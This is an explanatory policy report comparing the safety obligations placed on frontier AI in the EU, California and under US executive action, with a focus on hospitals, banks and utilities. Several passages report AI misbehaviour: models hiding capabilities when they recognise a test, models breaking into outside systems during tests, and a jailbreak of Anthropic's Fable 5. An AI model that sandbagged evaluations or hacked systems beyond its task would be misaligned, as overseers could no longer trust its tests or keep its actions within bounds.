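# Safety obligations for frontier AI in healthcare, finance and infrastructure: a comparison across jurisdictions

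## What is a frontier AI system, and what kinds of rule can apply to it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Hospitals, banks and utilities now use these systems, some of which act without waiting for a person's approval. Legislatures in the European Union, California, South Korea and elsewhere have passed laws specifically about AI. Medical-device authorities, bank supervisors and energy regulators apply older powers to whatever technology their sectors adopt. Much of what authorities have published on AI is advice, and the US executive branch in particular relies more on requests than on commands. The obligations of a hospital or bank therefore depend on what the system is, who made it, and what kind of document sets them out.

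### Models, systems and agents

A general-purpose AI model is software trained on very large amounts of text, images or other data that can do many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, while OpenAI's ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications.

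The distinction between a model and a system affects who must comply with a rule. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that a duty on a model falls on its developer, while a duty on a system can also fall on the firm that integrates or uses it. Of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, all outside the United States and China, only the EU distinguishes models from systems in binding law. In the others, it is often unclear which of the two a rule covers.

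There is no agreed definition of frontier AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used in training, and includes agents built on such models. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

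A threshold based on computing power lets a developer work out before training whether the law will apply. It also becomes outdated, because computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, and Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training. California's law partly allows for this by counting the computing power spent on later modifications and requiring a state department to review the definition by January 2027 and every year after that. A definition based on capability doesn't become outdated in the same way, but it can leave a company unsure whether the rule covers it.

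An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the split between user and agent as one between goals and solutions. The user sets the goal, and the agent works out the means, revises them as new information comes in, calls on other software (including other AI systems) and acts directly on the outside world, for instance by making a payment. In a hospital, an agent could book an appointment itself rather than only draft a referral for a doctor to sign.

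Regulators find the second kind harder. Regulation generally assumes that the people running an activity can foresee and control its risks. Reed and colleagues argue that agents weaken both assumptions. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision helps, though they warn that people may come to approve whatever the machine suggests.

### How one model reaches a ward, a credit department and a control room

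Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, which is more than almost any hospital or water company can afford. Largely for this reason, developers sell access to a finished model, and other companies adapt it. These companies may train the model further on specialised material, such as radiological images, or leave it unchanged, connect it to a customer's databases and filter its inputs and outputs.

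The same model could summarise patients' notes on a ward, assemble the file for a loan decision and help a control-room engineer sort through alarms. These would be three products, probably with different names, and each would have its own set of regulators. A weakness introduced in training could appear in all three. Schwab and colleagues add that nobody can see the full range of a model's capabilities by looking at a single application.

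The chain runs from the model developer to the product maker, then to the hospital, bank or utility, and finally to the patients, borrowers and households affected by the results. In the EU AI Act, a "provider" is the company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, so the model developer can be the provider of the model and the product maker the provider of the system. A "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system in its work. The academic literature does not use these terms consistently. Reed and colleagues, for example, call the product maker the deployer and the hospital or bank the user.

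No single party in this chain has all the relevant knowledge. The developer knows the model's limits but not what a particular hospital will do with it. The product maker adapts the model to the setting where harm would occur, though it is often smaller and less technically able than the developer. The bank understands its own use best but may never hear about a failure that the developer found months earlier. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole burden on any one party would make it answer for things it can neither know nor control.

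Lawmakers can place duties at each stage of the AI supply chain, and the EU's AI Act does so at all three. Model developers must pass information down the chain, makers of high-risk systems must establish that those systems are safe before selling them, and deployers must oversee them in use. California's statute applies only to developers. Banking supervisors mostly start with the deployer, which is the bank.

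### Rules for all sectors and rules for one

Lawyers call a rule horizontal when it regulates AI itself, wherever AI is used. The EU AI Act is the leading example. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists robot-assisted surgery, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses the Act covers. A sectoral rule governs a field of activity, such as banking, and covers the AI used in it. Schwab and colleagues mapped 101 instruments and classed 25 of them as sectoral.

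Regulating by sector is quick because the regulator already has a register of firms and powers over them, but it reaches only those firms. A financial supervisor can question a bank about its AI agent without having any authority over the company that trained the model. Four of the sectoral provisions in the sample, three from Singapore and one from the UK, called for evaluation of the model itself, but none was enforceable.

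When a regulator borrows an incident-reporting duty from an older regime, the duty keeps that regime's triggers, such as a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction. Even a serious AI failure may go unreported if it causes none of these. Horizontal law can close such gaps, but it is general. Reed and colleagues note that the information a model developer supplies under the AI Act will not describe the risks of one bank's particular use. An EU hospital or bank must comply with both kinds of rule.

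Healthcare, finance and infrastructure had strong regulators long before frontier AI, partly because patients cannot test drugs, depositors cannot audit banks, and households cannot switch to another electricity grid. Failures in these sectors also harm many people besides the immediate customer. Disasters prompted some of the legislation. In 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed about a hundred people, the US Congress required drug makers to show that new drugs were safe. In 2005, two years after a blackout across the north-east, it provided for mandatory grid reliability standards. Financial regulation aims to protect the financial system as well as its customers, and most countries require financial firms to obtain authorisation before they open for business.

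Frontier AI thus entered sectors that already had licences, inspectors and reporting lines. Nothing comparable existed for the companies that train the models. Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues found governing general-purpose AI, close to four in five existed before they took on AI work.

### Degrees of legal force

From strongest to weakest, an obligation can take these forms:

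1. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. Breaking it is unlawful, and the text usually names the penalty. The EU AI Act belongs here even though its official title is "Regulation", since EU regulations are legislation that applies directly in every member state.
2. A regulation made under a statute fills in detail, using power that the legislature has delegated to a ministry or agency. It binds just as firmly, within the limits of the parent law. South Korea has a decree of this kind beneath its AI Framework Act. Such instruments are rare so far: Schwab and colleagues found six among their 101, and only the Korean one sits under a horizontal AI statute.
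3. A licence condition binds the holder of the licence and nobody else. UK law, for example, bars firms from providing specified financial services without authorisation, and the authority that grants permission can restrict it or take it away.
4. A supervisory expectation is guidance from a regulator that licenses and inspects the firm. It creates no new law, but a firm that ignores it can expect questions at the next inspection, and the regulator can act under existing law if the firm's controls are poor.
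5. Guidance is an authority's statement of what it recommends or how it reads the law. It imposes no duty of its own. Following it can still pay, because some regulators go easier on a firm that did so and failed anyway.
6. A voluntary commitment is a company's own promise. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of frontier models, by the count of Bengio and colleagues.

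The order describes legal form, which is an imperfect guide to how organisations behave. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued a note on AI that is formally guidance, but a bank that disregards it risks losing its licence.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found earlier banking guidance to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The finding did not make the guidance binding on banks, because the Act concerns whether agencies must submit their rules to Congress. But it suggests that calling a document "guidance" may not settle its legal status.

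Voluntary commitments can also become legal requirements. Developers' safety frameworks began as voluntary, but Senate Bill 53 now requires the largest developers to publish one and comply with it, or face a fine.

US executive orders do not fit on this scale. An executive order is a written directive from the President, normally to government officials and agencies, and does not by itself bind companies. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, and that a later president can generally revoke it. An order usually affects companies indirectly, when an agency acts on it using powers the agency already holds. These limits apply to Executive Order 14409, on frontier models with strong cyber capabilities. A simpler example is the September 2026 order that requires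 federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Banking regulators have changed their wording as a result, but the order does not require banks to change theirs.

### Four questions for any instrument

Four questions distinguish most of these documents: whom they address, what they require, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach. Senate Bill 53 can serve as the example of binding rules. A good test case for guidance is *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of US national banks, issued in November. The answers for it below rely on a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

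| Question | Senate Bill 53 | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The OCC's own bank examiners |
| What does it require? | Among other things, a report of any critical safety incident within 15 days | Nothing of banks; examiners are to fit their review to the importance of each AI use |
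| Who checks? | California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports | Nobody checks banks against the framework, though examiners inspect their use of AI |
| What follows a breach? | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek | No penalty under the framework itself |

Even the binding rule has gaps. Its penalty clause covers only the large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't. The statute does not require any official to inspect a model before release, and it places no obligations on a Los Angeles hospital that uses one.

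The OCC framework is weaker than one might expect from a supervisor, because the OCC has expressly said that it sets no supervisory expectations. Banks will probably study it anyway, because it lists what examiners may look at, including whether a bank has written down what an AI agent may do, which systems it can reach and when a person must step in. The same examiners still apply ordinary banking law. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* describes a revised enforcement policy under which the OCC may take action against a large or complex bank over practices that it would treat more leniently at a community bank.

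## What does the EU AI Act require, and from when?

The EU AI Act imposes two separate sets of duties relevant to frontier AI. The first applies to companies that develop general-purpose AI models, however the models are later used. The second applies to high-risk AI systems, which must meet safety requirements because of their use or product type. Some of these duties fall on the company that sells the system and others on the hospital, bank or utility that uses it.

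The duties on models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties on high-risk systems have not started. Many were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Being based outside the EU does not exempt a company from either set. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that it covers any provider that puts a model or system on the EU market, as well as foreign companies if people in the EU use their system's output.

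### Duties on every general-purpose model

The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 53* requires a developer to document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The developer must give this documentation on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. Finally, it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

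Article 53 mostly requires documentation. Developers must record the tests they run, but the article does not require any particular test. Developers that release a model openly, with its parameters and a free licence, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

The duties begin when a model goes on the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company also puts its model on the market when it sells a system with the model inside. A model is exempt if the company uses it purely internally, for processes that aren't essential to serving others and don't affect people's rights. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

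### Extra duties on models with systemic risk

A risk counts as systemic under the Act only if it significantly affects the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health and security. It must also be able to spread through products that other companies build on the model.

Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, so a model under the threshold isn't necessarily exempt. The FAQ adds that the Commission's guidelines on these questions are not binding but will be the basis for its enforcement. A bank that fine-tunes a model becomes a model provider only in exceptional cases.

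Under Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, releasing or using the model
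- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against cyberattack

Article 55 sets no date for the evaluation. Recital 114, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, calls for developers to evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", through internal or independent external testing as appropriate. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot create a duty by themselves. There is a strong case for reading Article 55 as requiring tests before release, but little support for reading it as requiring outside testers. Developers do not need an authority's approval to release a model.

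### How the Code of Practice turns Article 55 into steps

The Act doesn't define a state-of-the-art evaluation or an acceptable level of risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. According to the chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, independent experts appointed by the Commission led the nine-month drafting of the safety chapter, with feedback from developers and civil society.

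A developer that follows the Code's safety chapter starts by identifying risks. *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of a comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes a structured process for listing them. The developer considers the model's capabilities, other possible sources of risk, and evidence that isn't specific to the model. It must also consider four risks that the Code names: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

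The developer then has to test the model, and the Code sets fairly demanding standards for the tests. A dangerous model can look harmless because the testers prompted it badly, gave it too little computing time or left out tools that a real attacker would have. Researchers call this under-elicitation. A model may also hide what it can do when it recognises a test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use methods that are at least state of the art and minimise both problems, and the methods must match the abilities of likely attackers and the way customers will use the model. Testers might give the model more computing time, connect it to tools or train it further. The comparison found some of these methods in published results, including weapons-related tests that gave a model five attempts at each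 task. Matching expected use is especially important for agents, because a model with access to other software can do things it can't do in a chat window.

After testing a model, signatories decide whether its systemic risks are acceptable. They commit to base their choices about developing, releasing and using the model on that decision, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). They also assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring those risks at every level of the company. But each developer writes its own criteria for "acceptable", so two signatories could both follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

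None of the four named risks concerns how well a model summarises a patient's notes or assesses a borrower, so a model can pass every test under the Code and still do either job badly.

### What signing the Code does, and who signed

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer's duties under the Act are the same either way. Under Articles 53 and 55, a developer that signs may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while one that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

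Signing the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, under which authorities would treat it as compliant unless there was evidence to the contrary. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, confirms this in its recitals and describes the Code as having "limited legal effect". Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can create the presumption. As of October, the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models, according to Marcelin (2026) in the European Parliament briefing *AI Act – Implementation timeline*. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act, a form of binding EU legislation.

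Signatories mainly get an easier relationship with the regulator. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that other parts of the Code are "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta refused to sign, arguing that Europe was on the wrong path. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list.

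Several of the most widely used open models come from companies that have not signed the Code. A utility that buys a product built on one of these models cannot assume that the developer followed the Code's testing method. Any alternative evidence the developer gives the Commission is subject to confidentiality rules, so the utility may never see it.

### What the maker of a high-risk system must do

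An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or serving as a safety component in critical infrastructure. It can also be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, if that law requires an outside body to check the product. Most duties fall on the system's provider, usually the product maker.

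The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out the central requirement, which is risk management. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and keep updating the analysis with data from systems already in use. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

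Article 9 also contains the Act's clearest rule on testing before use. The provider must test the system before selling it or putting it into service, and must set the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing begins. The Act doesn't specify these thresholds, so the maker of a tool that sorts emergency patients might, for example, decide what share of urgent cases the tool may miss, and then measure whether it stays within that limit. Tests may take place in real-world conditions, and the 2026 amendment extended that option to medical devices and other regulated products.

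Articles 10 to 15 add more specific requirements:

- Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data used in training, validation and testing. A product maker that builds on someone else's frontier model has usually never seen most of the training data, so this may be the hardest requirement for it to meet without the developer's help.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.
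- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that investigators can later reconstruct what it did.
- Article 13 requires instructions that tell the deployer how to use the system and what its limits are.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to override its output or stop it, and the provider has to help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.
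- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. A provider that meets the essential requirements of the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products can count that towards the cybersecurity part.

Article 14 partly addresses the concern that people will approve whatever an agent suggests. But it governs the system's design, and even a well-placed stop button doesn't help much if the agent has made a payment before anyone looks.

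Before sale or first use, the system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the provider's remaining steps, which include a signed declaration, the CE mark, and registration where the Act requires it. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside body, so the maker of a credit-scoring system or of a safety component for a power grid does its own assessment. A regulated product goes through the procedure in its own product law, with the AI requirements added. Where that law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can do so only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Most of those AI standards do not exist yet.

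The amendment added a list of technology codes that assessment bodies must use to state which systems they are competent to check. One code covers systems built on general-purpose models, and another, for emerging technologies, includes "Agentic AI".

Updates can also require a new assessment. The Act treats a later change as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. Developers replace frontier models every few months, so a product maker using one must either plan for such changes in its first assessment or be ready to repeat it.

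### What the hospital, bank or utility must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system and make sure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

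Employers must also tell staff before introducing a high-risk system at work. Anyone using a listed system to make or support decisions about people, such as loan applicants, must tell them that AI is involved. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules already in financial services law.

Article 26 does not require deployers to test a system before using it. The closest equivalent is in Article 27. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a commentary on the Act, explains that public authorities using high-risk systems, and organisations using them to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, must first assess the effects on fundamental rights. This assessment is a written analysis of who could be harmed and how, which a bank could complete without running the system.

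| Duty | Who carries it out | Does it involve testing before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation (Article 55) | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Yes, for large-scale dangers, and in particular before first release |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider of the high-risk system | Yes, for the intended use, and always before sale or first use |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Provider or an outside body | It is a check before sale that draws on the provider's test results |
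| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers | No, it is a written analysis before use |
| Oversight and monitoring (Article 26) | Deployer | No |

Under the Act, the developer tests the model and the product maker tests the product for its intended use. But no provision in the table requires the hospital to try the product on its own patients' records, with its own staff, before relying on it.

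### The calendar after the 2026 amendment

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55, for models released from that date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models; disclosure rules for chatbots and other transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
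| 2 August 2027 | Articles 53 and 55, for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the regulated products covered by Annex I |

The Act treats older models and systems differently from new ones. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These models include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs of the Code's safety chapter gave as examples of models with systemic risk. The rules already apply to anything released since August 2025.

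High-risk systems put on the market before the relevant deadline are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, and this exemption has no general end date. It also covers further units of the same type and model. A bank could begin using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and stay outside Article 26 until the system's design changed significantly. This gives providers a reason to launch early, although a product built on a frontier model may not keep the same design for long. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some state-run hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

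### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The official reason for the delay is that the standards and enforcement authorities were not ready. Articles 9 to 15 use words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", and companies were waiting for harmonised standards to clarify what these meant in practice. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but according to Marcelin, the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a revised deadline of August 2025. Many member states were also slow to set up enforcement authorities. According to the amending law's recitals, starting on time in those conditions would have raised costs without justification. The European Parliament's *AI Act: deal on simplification measures* (2026), announcing the provisional agreement in May, likewise explained that standards and support measures should be in place first.

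There was also political pressure. Haynes, a public policy professor writing in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, describes how large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, and how the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, complained that regulation was holding back industrial AI. Some civil society groups saw the amendment as a retreat from rights they had fought for. Banks were pleased with the extra time, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

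The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) raises a different objection in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" and arguing that they only gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and wanted the amendment to reduce those demands. On this view, a company facing excessive requirements in 2026 will face much the same ones in 2027.

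Raposo is largely right about the listed uses. Articles 9, 14 and 15 impose the same core requirements on a credit-scoring system as before, but they apply sixteen months later. The amendment changed more for products. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety. It moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into machinery law. It also required the Commission to identify, by August 2027, AI Act requirements that the Commission can limit because product law already gives equivalent protection.

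The case for delay depends on whether the standards are published. The standards bodies published one, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. The Commission's guidance on combining the AI Act with product law is due by 1 August 2027, and its template for monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk deadline. The new deadlines apply even if this work is late, so in late 2027 companies could again face a deadline before it is finished.

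### What is enforceable in December 2026

Articles 53 and 55 already bind the developer of a frontier model released this year and used in a hospital's diagnostic tool, a bank's loan system and a utility's control-room assistant. Only the Commission enforces these articles, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the measures available to it since August. The Commission could now act if the developer skipped adversarial testing or protected the model poorly against theft.

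The high-risk duties are not yet enforceable. Until they are, the makers of the three products don't have to test them under Article 9 or put them through the AI Act's conformity assessment, and the three organisations don't have to assign trained overseers or keep logs under Article 26. These duties begin in December 2027 for the loan system, and for the utility's assistant if it is a safety component. They begin in August 2028 for the diagnostic tool if it is a medical device that qualifies as high-risk.

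A few duties already apply to the hospital, bank and utility. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* stresses that the amendment did not suspend the bans on certain practices or the transparency duties due in August 2026. Under the transparency duties, a chatbot's provider must ensure that a bank's customers can tell they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious. The bank itself can be the provider if it commissioned the system and runs it under its own name. All three organisations must also take measures to help their staff understand AI, but since July 2026 the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

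The only AI Act testing duty in force for these products concerns the model's potential for large-scale harm. A hospital that wants evidence that the diagnostic tool works on patients like its own has to rely on medical-device law or negotiate for that evidence in the contract.

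## What does the US executive branch ask of frontier developers, and can it compel them?

Congress has passed no equivalent of Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act, so the US executive branch mostly has to ask developers for what the EU requires of them. It asks for early access to models with strong cyber capabilities, and in September 2026 six companies promised it internal controls and outside audits. Neither the request nor the promise is legally binding. Yet in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours, and two weeks later OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. Critics on the left and right say this amounts to licensing.

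### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding the software flaws that hackers exploit. Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for early access (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

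The classified testing process measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and the government sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the order gives a developer no right to learn why its model did or did not qualify.

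The framework for early access is voluntary. A developer that takes part can:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose those partners, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no interval between the two releases, and it doesn't make either depend on the test results. In May, Trump declined to sign a nearly identical draft that provided for 90 days, because he considered it too regulatory. A 90-day review could have used up much of a frontier model's short commercial life.

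The final clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This stops an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for such a requirement, but doesn't limit any power the agency has from elsewhere to impose one. Section 5 expressly preserves the authority that agencies have under other laws, such as export control law.

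The tests also cover only one kind of danger and, like those under the EU's Code of Practice, don't measure how well a model handles drug doses or credit risk. Section 2 of the order matters more to hospitals, banks and utilities than the tests do, because it directs federal help with cyber defence to them.

### An unpublished framework and an older testing programme

The companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported the same day that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

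The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, listed what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether a participating developer may still share its models with foreign governments. The last point affects the UK, whose AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

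Government testing of frontier models began before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that this testing is voluntary and that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and calls the move a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

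Five leading developers had therefore accepted some government testing before Trump signed the order. The order doesn't name CAISI, though. It has the NSA decide which models are covered, and asks the three lead agencies only to consult CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The unpublished framework presumably sets out how the two sets of tests relate.

### The White House Accord

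Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after several companies disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. No Microsoft executive is listed, although the company had signed a CAISI testing agreement in May.

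The Accord calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models. First, the company should monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. This monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, a separate internal team should check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

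Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, but government examiners can also inspect a bank on site. The Accord has no equivalent. The outside auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and no public body verifies that the audit took place. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the Accord, and Mascellino confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

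The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the pact only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The pact's text is consistent with both readings, since it mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

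On paper, the Accord's outside audits go further than Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which probably doesn't require outside testers. The main legal risk for a company that broke its promise would come from outside the Accord. It could face a deception claim if it told customers or investors about an audit that never happened.

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which renamed AI "Super Intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the new term covers the same systems that federal law defines as AI, so the order doesn't change any developer's duties.

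### How the Commerce Department took two models off the market

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. This included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

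US export controls can apply to people inside the country because the rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, wherever it happens. A company that doesn't know the citizenship of most of its hundreds of millions of users would in practice have to cut off everyone to comply with a ban on foreigners. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers that night but kept its other models available.

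The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the tip apparently came from Amazon. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

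Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also noted that the government had relied on verbal evidence and that no expert-led evaluation had been reported. Anthropic had also worked with US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers in the weeks before the launch, attacking Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

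Anthropic objected to the directive but complied, and the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after it had withdrawn them. In its statement, the company still supported letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that Congress creates a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

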